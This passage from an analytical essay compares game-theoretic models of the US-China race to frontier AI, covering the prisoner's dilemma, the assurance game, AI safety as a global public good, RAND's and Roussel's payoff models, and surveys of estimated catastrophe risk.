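If a government's rival might keep developing frontier AI, the government could invoke the precautionary principle to justify racing as well as stopping, because domination by that rival is also an enormous harm of uncertain probability.

A year later, Martin and Kelly (2026) appealed to self-interest instead, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This goes further than saying that both would be better off if both held back, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of their model, the claim holds only if q is above the crossover.

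However, neither government can choose mutual restraint on its own, so the argument also depends on what each can learn about the other. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that some ways of constraining frontier development allow for verification, reporting and independent audits.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, states that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust between the two governments. In the model, a state must assign a high enough probability to its rival holding back, but it can do so without believing in the rival's good intentions.

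Boris Babic and Brian Wong (Fortune, 2026) use the stag hunt more loosely, comparing it to AI competition as a whole. Their stag includes the gains from commerce and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other. Governments may well value these things, but this doesn't show that they would give up a decisive lead to keep them.

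### Leaders who want more than survival

The crossover depends on how much leaders value winning. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that the value of winning could exceed the harm from a catastrophe, because the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values. If W were twice D, q would have to exceed two-thirds for restraint to be the better choice. The reader doubted that real leaders calculate this way. The post's author replied that most government leaders do not take into account the hope of living almost indefinitely. The reader expected them to start considering it at about the time they began to take the risk of extinction seriously, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

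Governments can also want power for its own sake. The National Institute for Public Policy believes that China wants to change the international order. If China therefore valued victory enough to race whatever the United States did, mutual restraint would be impossible, and the United States would have to race too, even if it cared only about survival.

Katzke and Futerman's argument does not apply to a government that would risk its survival for dominance. They are answering people who say that the United States must race to protect itself, and those people cannot consistently hold that dominance is worth any risk, however large. Even a government that seeks dominance may hold back if it thinks catastrophe is likely enough, since it would gain nothing from a victory that destroyed it.

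### Leaders who think the danger is small

Leaders may also believe that q is below the crossover. The post notes that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10 percent or more for an AI catastrophe, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called the probability "not zero". Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. If a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to reach the crossover.

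But the heads of companies do not decide national policy, and those who give high estimates have kept building. Their companies may be in an assurance game in which each expects the others to race. Or each company may think its own system would be safer than its rivals'. This belief would put them back in a prisoner's dilemma, because whether a company gains by building while its rivals hold back depends on the chance of losing control of its own system.

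The same problem arises if a state can race more safely when it races alone. The post assumes that q is the same whether one state races or both do, while Aschenbrenner expects a large lead to leave time for precautions. If q were 20 percent in a close race but 5 percent for a lone racer, racing alone would yield 0.50 in the example above, and mutual restraint would no longer be an equilibrium. Katzke and Futerman's argument is a partial reply. A decisive advantage requires very rapid improvement, which would be hard to control even without a competitor, and a lone racer would have to hurry if it feared that its rival would attack or start racing again.

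Leaders' beliefs may change. *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), an essay about the paper by Roussel and his colleagues, acknowledges that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks. It also finds that experts, the public and policymakers have become more worried since 2023.

Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their calculations ruled this out before the first test. According to the post, the race for the bomb would also have been an assurance game if the risk had been high enough. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that nobody can offer similar reassurance about superintelligence, because a system's behaviour before it becomes superintelligent does not reveal how it will behave afterwards. This doesn't prove that q is high, but it makes it hard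 for a government to justify confidence that q is close to zero.

### The equilibrium in which both race

Mutual racing is also an equilibrium in an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman suggest that rational governments that recognized each other as rational would need little more to trust an agreement, since neither would gain by breaking it. But it is also rational for a government to race if it expects its rival to, so rationality alone does not determine which equilibrium they will reach. In five of the nine cases in the table of required confidence, a government that thought its rival equally likely to race or hold back would race.

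Leaders could publicly promise to hold back, and they would lose some credibility if they broke their word. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise would have much influence when survival was at stake. They have more confidence in verification, which does not change the payoffs but lets each side see whether the other is keeping the agreement.

### If the advantage is not decisive

Katzke and Futerman ask only what follows if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, so doubts about whether it would, such as Fearon's in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, do not refute them. If AI spread gradually through many economies, the side that came second could catch up, which would remove much of the reason to race but also much of Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint. Rivals would have less reason to attack, and a system that could not defeat an army might do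 less harm if it escaped. W and D could both be smaller, but the crossover depends on their ratio, so the race could still be either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

The danger of war depends less on whether the advantage is real than on how adversaries see it. Patell and Guest argue that a dramatic shift of power may be technically impossible, but the risk of extreme preventive action could still rise if adversaries saw American AI development as a severe enough threat. They could then attack the United States to prevent a decisive advantage that it would never have gained.

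## The view that AI safety is a global public good

The prisoner's dilemma and assurance game views both concern whether to hold back or race. Making AI safe also takes work that has less to do with speed, such as finding ways to control advanced systems, testing them and reporting accidents. Many people who would benefit from this work do not pay for it. On a third view, AI safety is therefore a global public good, and free riding is the main obstacle to it.

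*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. Its sixteen authors come from Chinese and Western universities and from organisations such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing and Singapore.

### Why safety would be undersupplied

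A company that makes its AI systems safer bears the cost itself, but it also protects people who aren't its customers. If it discovers a better method, its rivals will probably learn of it, because AI researchers often publish papers and share code. Each company or government can therefore hope to benefit from safety work that others pay for. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that total spending on safety will be too low.

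According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), the costs fall on those who must slow development, limit how they deploy a system, or pay for emergency capacity that may never be used. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. In one version of the model, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The company's customers lose some service, while everyone in the world benefits from the lower risk.

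Free riding does not always reduce the supply to zero. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of expected harm worldwide. A country that would suffer 4 percent of that harm gains $4 billion, so it won't pay for the programme alone. One that would suffer 25 percent gains $25 billion and will pay even if every other country free-rides. But it would not pay alone for a $30 billion programme that prevented the same harm, although the world would gain $70 billion net.

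A great power could also supply safety by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. Blomquist and colleagues warn that rivals may see such unilateral decisions as a bid for advantage and speed up their own AI development.

### What exactly is the public good?

"AI safety" covers many things. Blomquist and colleagues list seven that could be the public good, drawn from international statements, academic work and a workshop, but do not choose among them.

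| Candidate | The good that everyone would share | What the world would suffer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Safe and controllable AI systems | Uncontrolled systems and catastrophic failures |
| Scientific understanding | Shared knowledge of what AI can do and of its risks | Isolated and fragmented research |
| Governance capabilities | Effective ways of governing AI | Gaps in regulation and failures of coordination |
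| Development infrastructure | A fair chance for every country to develop AI | Digital divides |
| Human agency | Human autonomy and dignity | Automated oppression |
| Safety knowledge commons | Collective expertise in AI safety | Gaps in knowledge that lead to failures |
| Beneficial AI systems | AI that serves humanity's interests | Harmful or misaligned systems |

Some items on the list fit the definition better than others. Two countries can use the same research finding at once, but they cannot run different jobs on the same chip at the same time, so much of the infrastructure is an ordinary private good. Blomquist and colleagues accept this for computing power, research funding and skilled people, which they treat as means of producing safety.

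They also identify difficulties with the frame. It may weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states by spreading responsibility over everyone. It may also be unfair to developing countries, which build little frontier AI but could lose access to it if safety rules slow its spread. Governments raised a similar complaint in climate negotiations and won recognition of "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all countries have duties but not the same ones.

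The remaining difficulty is that research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better tools for seeing how a model works internally help people supervise it, but also help them build stronger models. Blomquist and colleagues think companies can share shutdown mechanisms, incident procedures and many tests without this problem. It is harder to avoid in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

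### Who has adopted the phrase

The phrase is older than the paper. In October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together leading scientists from China and the West, declared that AI safety was a global public good and asked the main developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety (IDAIS 2023). The group met in Venice in September 2024 and issued the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS 2024). It asked governments to cooperate on safety even while they competed over capabilities, and proposed emergency agreements, proof of safety before companies deploy the most capable models, and international research funds.

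Chinese academic and government institutions had released the report *AI Safety as Global Public Goods* in Shanghai that July. Blomquist and colleagues list it in their appendix with two documents that use "global public good" for something other than AI safety. A United Nations advisory body used the term for pooled scientific knowledge, and the Manhattan Declaration used it for AI itself. *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*, from GZERO Media, reports that the declaration's signatories included officials from Alibaba and IBM.

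The Chinese government, too, has mostly used the term for AI itself. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (World AI Conference, 2025) called AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". China's State Council repeated the description a month later, according to *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (Jiang, 2025). In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi said China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI", and promised developing countries 5,000 training places and help with a weather-warning system. He also said AI must always remain under human control, but did not call such control a public good.

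The two uses of "public good" can imply conflicting policies. Governments should spread AI as widely as possible if AI itself is the public good, but they may have to keep some dangerous capabilities from spreading if the public good is safety. Official Chinese support for AI as a public good is therefore weak evidence that Beijing sees safety as a free-rider problem.

Some 2026 statements by scientists put more weight on shared danger. The IDAIS statement from London (published in full by Tsinghua AIR, a Chinese research institute, 2026) describes AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a "common threat" and says the leading AI powers, especially the United States and China, have a particular responsibility to coordinate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, still appeals to "the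 global public good", but it also argues that sharing research on AI's risks is often in each country's own interest.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a narrower group, a global coalition on AI safety led by the United States (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Such a coalition could withhold test results from outsiders, making the results a club good, one that many can share but members can deny to others. But it could not stop outsiders from benefiting from a lower risk of catastrophe.

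### How the incentive differs from task to task

Free riding is a much bigger problem for some kinds of safety work than for others. Suppose each of five countries can spend 4 on a safety task, and each gets a benefit of 10 if all five do so. In a summation task, every contribution adds 2 to every country's benefit. In a weakest-link task, nobody benefits unless all five contribute. In a best-shot task, everyone gets the full 10 if even one country contributes. The table shows one country's net benefit.

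| Type of task | Pays when the other four pay | Refuses when the other four pay | Pays when nobody else does | Refuses when nobody else does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Weakest-link | 6 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Best-shot | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

In the summation task, a country does better by refusing in both cases. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) gives a general condition for this. If there are n players and each gets back λ for every unit that anyone contributes, free riding is the dominant strategy when λ is between 1/n and 1, although all would be better off if all contributed. Here n is 5 and λ is 0.5. A country with a λ above 1 would contribute whatever the others did, and Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

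In the weakest-link task, a country should pay if it is more than 40 percent confident that all four others will. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to pay, each must be about 80 percent likely to do so. With only one other country, 40 percent would be enough. The best-shot task is close to chicken, but if it cost 12 instead of 4, no country would pay for it alone, even though the five together would gain 50.

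**Published alignment research** is mainly a best-shot good. Once someone publishes a method that works, every developer can use it, and a second team that finds the same method adds little. Blomquist and colleagues put formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) in this category. Many small findings may have to accumulate before a breakthrough, so the research has a summation element too.

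A company can read about a safety method for free, but may have to spend money or accept a slower product to apply it. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so publishing more research will not be enough if companies lack a reason to apply it.

Restraint at the frontier is closer to a weakest-link good, because the least restrained capable developer determines how advanced the world's most advanced AI system is. If four developers are cautious and a fifth goes ahead, the four cannot make up for it.

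The weakest-link description fits better when each system is more dangerous. If five developers each build a system with an independent 50 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 97 percent. The first developer to stop lowers that chance only to 94 percent, while the last to stop lowers it from 50 percent to zero. If each system instead has a 10 percent chance of escaping, the total risk is 41 percent. The first developer to stop then lowers the risk by 6.6 percentage points, and the last lowers it by 10. The developers' contributions are much closer to equal in this case, so safety is more like a summation good.

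**The security of model weights** is a clearer case. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. If five companies have equally capable models, a thief needs to break into only the one with the worst security, and can then copy the weights freely. The weakest link is the least secure of the leading companies, because a badly protected company with an old model matters much less.

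Some developers also publish their models' weights. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones. Perfect security at the leading companies would therefore keep a dangerous capability scarce for only about that long, unless the developers of open models also took precautions. A few are working on such precautions. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, and Concordia AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The London statement recommends removing dangerous biological information from open models' training data, because developers cannot recall a model after releasing it.

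**Spending on evaluation and incident reporting** is closer to summation. Each test covers some of the ways a system can fail, and each report adds to what developers know about accidents. If one company refuses to report, the others can still learn from each other's reports. But a report can embarrass the company that makes it, while most of the benefit goes to others, so the standard free-rider argument fits best here. Designing a new test is partly a best-shot task, since others can copy the design, but somebody still has to run it on every new model.

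Blomquist and colleagues classify assessment standards as a summation task as well, but they treat basic monitoring in every country as a weakest-link task. The weakest-link classification makes sense if the purpose of monitoring is to find dangerous projects, because developers could move to a country without monitoring, but it makes less sense if the purpose is to learn from accidents.

Contributions to such work must also continue for years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but that the requirement ended after a change of administration.

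### When safety can be kept private or sold

Companies can profit from some safety work. Casper and Mindermann report that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A company that makes its agents more reliable can charge for the improvement and keep the method secret. Free riding may not be much of a problem where customers will pay for safety.

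Defenders of the public-good view can reply that a secret method is only a means to safety. Even if a company keeps its method from rivals, it cannot limit the lower risk of a worldwide catastrophe to its own customers. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, where the product's price does not reflect the harm to victims.

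Secrecy also wastes knowledge that others could use at little extra cost. Suppose a company spends 10 on research that earns it 12 if it keeps the results secret and 6 if it publishes them, while publication is worth 20 to everybody else. The company makes 2 by keeping the results secret and loses 4 by publishing. If it must publish, it won't do the research, which is why Blomquist and colleagues worry that an expectation of sharing could discourage private investment. But any payment between 6 and 20 from the others would make publication better than secrecy for everyone.

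Someone has to collect that payment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that governments could require AI companies to insure themselves through a body that they or their insurers jointly own. In effect, the members would have to join a shared safety research venture. This could work within one country, but foreign companies could stay out.

### Whether a shared task excuses the developers

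When a factory stops poisoning a river, people usually say that it has stopped doing harm, not that it is providing a public good. AI safety can be described in either way. The payoffs can be the same under both descriptions, but the descriptions suggest different answers to who should pay. If safety is a good that the world needs, every country might owe a contribution, but if danger is a harm that a few companies cause, those companies should pay to prevent it.

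Treating AI safety as a public good leaves open who should pay for it, so contributions need not be equal. Blomquist and colleagues describe the good as protection from harm that AI systems do to outsiders, which is compatible with making developers pay. They also suggest starting with national and regional rules, as governments did with nuclear, aviation and food safety, so that responsibility stays clear.

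Sorting the tasks also helps to assign responsibility. Few companies can advance the frontier or hold its most valuable model weights, so restraint and security are mostly the job of those companies and the governments that regulate them. Other countries can do more by funding research or reporting incidents. The World AI Conference's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) is mainly about sharing the benefits of AI, but it also calls on the leading companies in particular to develop it prudently. A government could still use the language of shared responsibility to avoid regulating its own companies.

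### The gain from outpacing a rival

A country that keeps burning coal while others cut their emissions saves money and may win some business from foreign steelmakers, but it does not gain the power to disarm other countries. A country that keeps developing AI while others stop might gain that power. The ordinary public-good model leaves out this first-mover advantage.

Even when restraint is a weakest-link good, a country can face the temptation of a prisoner's dilemma if refusing brings a large enough gain. In the weakest-link task above, a country that refuses while the other four pay gets 0, so it prefers to pay and get 6. If the task is restraint and refusing brings a lead worth 8, the country prefers to refuse. Blomquist and colleagues recognize this problem, writing that states may hesitate to spend on safety if they fear that their rivals will spend the same resources on offensive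 AI or economic advantage.

The best reply is that much safety work does not affect who is ahead. Casper and Mindermann argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn comes at "little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. This is plausible for incident reports and many tests, but it does not apply to restraint, because whoever holds back loses time to a rival.

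Alignment research falls in between because of the safety-capability paradox. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, with the strength of the rivalry again at 1.5, a state loses 3 by publishing a method that raises its rival's capability by 2. It should share the method only if it gains more than 3 from making the rival's systems safer.

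## How large the shared loss is next to the first-mover prize

Supporters and opponents of racing often agree that the winner would gain a great deal and that the race could end in catastrophe, but they disagree about which should count for more. In 2025, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon published a model at RAND that contains both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, and gives the exact point at which one turns into the other.

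### One model, two games

Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and racing, which is faster but sacrifices precautions. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receives a prize worth A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If at least one country races, both suffer an expected loss c from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

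Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect (A + B)/2. If it races, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference between the two is

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The first part of this expression, which we can call g, is the value of the extra chance of coming first. Racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile if g is larger than c.

If the rival races, the country suffers c whether or not it races too. Racing then gains it g and adds no further loss, so racing is always the better response. Both countries are worse off by c when both race than when both hold back, because their chances of winning are the same in either case. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when g exceeds c, and an assurance game when c exceeds g.

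For example, let first place be worth 100 and second place 20, and let a restrained country have a 30 percent chance of beating a racing one. Racing alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent. First place is worth 80 more than second, so g is 0.2 × 80, or 16. With an expected shared loss of 10, the payoffs are:

| c = 10 | Column holds back | Column races |
|---|---|---|
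| **Row holds back** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Row races** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the shared loss to 25 lowers every payoff except the one for mutual restraint:

| c = 25 | Column holds back | Column races |
|---|---|---|
| **Row holds back** | 60, 60 | 19, 51 |
| **Row races** | 51, 19 | 35, 35 |

A country whose rival holds back now prefers 60 to 51, so this is an assurance game.

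RAND does not calculate how much confidence the assurance game requires, but the answer is simple. A country that holds back gains c − g if its rival does the same and loses g if its rival races. Putting these into the formula for required confidence gives

p > g / ((c − g) + g) = g / c

If c is 25, each country should hold back only if it is more than 64 percent confident that the other will too. If c is 17, the game is still an assurance game, but the required confidence rises to 94 percent, so an agreement would be nearly as hard to reach as in a prisoner's dilemma. A country that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back should hold back only if the shared loss is at least twice g.

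The first prize matters only by how much it exceeds the second. If coming second were worth 60 instead of 20, g would fall to 8. A shared loss of 10 would then be enough for an assurance game, with a required confidence of 80 percent. The same would happen if racing raised a country's chance of winning to 60 percent instead of 70. If coming second were better than coming first, because the follower could copy the leader's work and avoid its mistakes, g would be negative and the game would be harmony.

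RAND's model excludes some possibilities by assumption. It gives no value to getting AGI sooner, so mutual racing can never be better than mutual restraint, which rules out deadlock. In the model, a second racer also adds no danger to what the first has already created. If a second racer did add danger, holding back could make sense even against a racing rival.

### When AGI could arrive in any round

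In a second version of the model, the countries choose a pace each round, and AGI may arrive in any round. Its arrival ends the game, so neither country can retaliate afterward, but they can still sustain restraint by each threatening to race permanently if the other breaks the agreement.

In the first matrix, leaving aside whatever the countries earn from AI before AGI arrives, a country that breaks the agreement gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI does not arrive, the rival starts racing too and the country can expect only 50. If the chance of arrival in each round is 10 percent, breaking the agreement is worth 51.6 on average, compared with 60 for keeping it. Breaking it is worth more only when the chance of arrival is above 62.5 percent, or in general above c/g. Restraint can therefore hold in a prisoner's dilemma if AGI is unlikely to arrive before the rival responds.

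RAND finds that restraint is easier to sustain if countries earn more along the way from steady development than from mutual racing, and harder if one country can earn a great deal along the way by racing alone.

However, the result generously assumes that a country's chance of winning depends only on what the two countries do in the current round, so a country that has raced alone loses its head start as soon as its rival joins in. Aschenbrenner fears that the head start would last after a breakout. If the country that broke the agreement kept its 70 percent chance of winning for good, it would get 66 whenever AGI arrived, and the threat to race in response would not deter it.

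### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues, who come from KU Leuven and several other institutions, also have two states choose between racing and pausing. In their model, however, the danger depends on who wins. A state that wins after pausing always has a safe system. One that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for both. They find four "worlds", depending on how costly a catastrophe would be and how far one state is ahead of the other:

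| World | What each state prefers | Corresponding game |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Includes the prisoner's dilemma |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Assurance game |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever the other does | Harmony |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Arises only when one state is ahead |

When the two states are equally capable, the boundaries between the first three worlds follow from the formulas in their appendix. The formulas need a value for σ, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. A low σ means that a small advantage in speed nearly decides the race, and a high σ leaves more to luck. With σ at 0.1, a state has these chances:

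| | Wins safely | Rival wins safely | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| **It races alone** | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| **It pauses alone** | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| **Both race** | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

If the winner takes everything, victory counts as 1, defeat as 0, and a catastrophe as some negative number. If that number is −2, a catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as victory is above it, a loss of 2.

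Against a rival that pauses, racing adds 19.5 percentage points to a state's chance of a safe victory and 12.3 points to the chance of catastrophe. It pays if a catastrophe costs less than 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6 times the value of winning. Against a rival that races, pausing gives up 24.3 points of safe victory and removes only 2.7 points of danger. It pays only if a catastrophe costs more than about 8.9 times the value of winning. Racing alone gives the state an 82 percent chance of coming first, safely or not. If σ is 0.2 instead, that chance falls to 68 percent, and both boundaries are much lower:

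| Cost of a catastrophe when σ = 0.1 | Cost of a catastrophe when σ = 0.2 | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Assurance game |
| Above 8.9 | Above 2.2 | Harmony |

The amount of trust the states need changes even more. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2, both values of σ produce an assurance game, but the required confidence is 79 percent when σ is 0.1 and only 6 percent when it is 0.2. It is so low at 0.2 because racing does not help much, which gives a state little reason to fear a rival that races.

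Roussel and colleagues interpret σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one state always wins, and σ affects only how much speed improves a state's chances. Leaders who doubted that anyone could build superintelligence would be in a different situation, because they would expect both a smaller prize and a smaller danger.

RAND's model has no region of harmony because a country that pauses gets no protection from a rival that races. In the model used here, a country that pauses still has some chance of winning, and its victory would be safe. The two models otherwise have the same structure, as does the simpler one that gave the crossover q > W/(W + D). If a lone racer were certain to win, the boundary between the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game would be at a cost of 2.3. The crossover formula gives the same boundary for a 15 percent risk,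 once its payoffs are converted to the same scale.

### How much depends on the 15 percent

Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent after looking at surveys of AI researchers. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but that 38 to 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an older survey, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent on average. The 15 percent is thus an assumption that falls between the answers to several different questions.

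None of those questions measures the difference in risk between racing and pausing, which is the quantity the model uses. A researcher who sees a 15 percent chance of disaster may think that most of that risk would remain even if development slowed down, whereas the model assumes that a pause removes all of it.

In the formulas, a state gains speed by giving up safety, so lowering the risk to 5 percent also reduces the speed it gains. The table shows the boundaries with and without this reduction in speed, for equally capable states with σ at 0.1.

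| Chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe | Prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe costs less than | Harmony if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5 percent, with a smaller gain in speed | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 percent, with the same gain in speed | 6.8 | 32 |

For someone who thinks racing is only a third as dangerous as the model assumes, and just as effective, restraint makes sense only if a catastrophe would be almost seven times as bad as winning would be good. People who picture the catastrophe as extinction might easily accept that ratio, but those who picture a large accident from which the world recovers probably would not.

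### Estimates of the danger

The most recent estimates come from AI systems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) prompted 241 language models to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10 percent, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence because the estimates probably reflect what people have written about the subject, including the results of earlier surveys. Kauk warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

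Some current and former researchers at the leading companies have given higher figures. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported in September that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the risk of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collected two much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

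Williams's estimate is the closest to the input required for the models, because it is for the case where nobody holds back. But it doesn't cover how much risk would remain after a slowdown. Also, a few people who chose to speak publicly may not represent their colleagues.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in several rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the following five years, first with no new precautions and then with "pragmatic" ones that were worth their cost.

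| Source of catastrophic harm | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The drop of about ten percentage points in the last row suggests the experts thought much of the danger from competition was avoidable. The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. Pragmatic precautions also need not include slowing down.

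The study also sets a low bar for catastrophe, since harm could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. RAND cites estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy, and $100 billion is less than 1 percent of that. A government hoping for a large share of the gains might readily accept a 10 percent chance of such a financial loss, but it would view the same chance of extinction very differently.

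Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of around 50 percent among a Harvard audience before a discussion of the subject. The audience had chosen to attend, and their question referred to "unimpeded" AI development. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their median was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. AI Impacts, the group behind that survey, says in its *FAQ* that changing the wording made little difference, since three of the four versions of the question had a median of 5 percent and the other had a median of 10 percent.

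These figures can be put into the RAND example, where g was 16. If c is the extra chance of catastrophe from racing multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do, the game becomes an assurance game once the harm exceeds 16 divided by that chance. The harm must exceed 1,600, or 16 times the first prize, if the extra chance is 1 percent, 320 if it is 5 percent, and 32 if it is 50 percent.

A government would therefore be in an assurance game if it accepted the median researcher's estimate of 5 percent, attributed all of that risk to racing and regarded extinction as far worse than defeat. But many researchers gave estimates near zero, and a government that agreed with them would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Averages hide this disagreement, which matters because a government may side with some of its advisers instead of averaging their views. The mean is 16.2 percent, more than three times the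 median, because a minority gave very high answers.

Public surveys measure concern, which is harder to put into a model because a "somewhat concerned" respondent could have a probability of 1 percent or 50 percent in mind. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 percent). Such opinions may make restraint more attractive to elected governments.

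### Would the winner's advantage be decisive?

The shared loss has to be compared with what a country gains by coming first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first country to build AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.

The size of the first-mover prize depends largely on how big a lead a country needs to dominate its rivals. A country with very advanced AI could probably dominate one that had only today's systems, but its rivals would have improved too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a ladder of capability levels. Perhaps a country on level 30 could overpower one on level 15, but not one on level 29. They also cite an argument from the history of earlier technologies that military strength depends largely on having many weapons. Robots and factories may not improve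 as quickly as software.

A large lead would also be hard to keep. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier can cost more than catching up with it. Rivals can train their own systems on a leading model's answers, or steal the model. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum placed AI companies at the second or third level of a five-level security scale, on which only the highest level protects against the most determined attacks by powerful states. Rivals that could not catch up might attack data centres instead.

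These doubts may not hold if AI rapidly improves itself, as Aschenbrenner expects, because a small lead could then become a very large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that such rapid growth would make a loss of control more likely, which would leave the winner with no advantage to use. A better defence of racing is that the most capable AI could help companies secure their models, making theft harder just when a lead mattered most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their arguments are inconclusive.

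They illustrate their argument by changing a prisoner's dilemma in two steps:

| | Races alone (T) | Neither races (R) | Both race (P) | Holds back alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **After counting the dangers of a race** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **After doubting the decisive advantage** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

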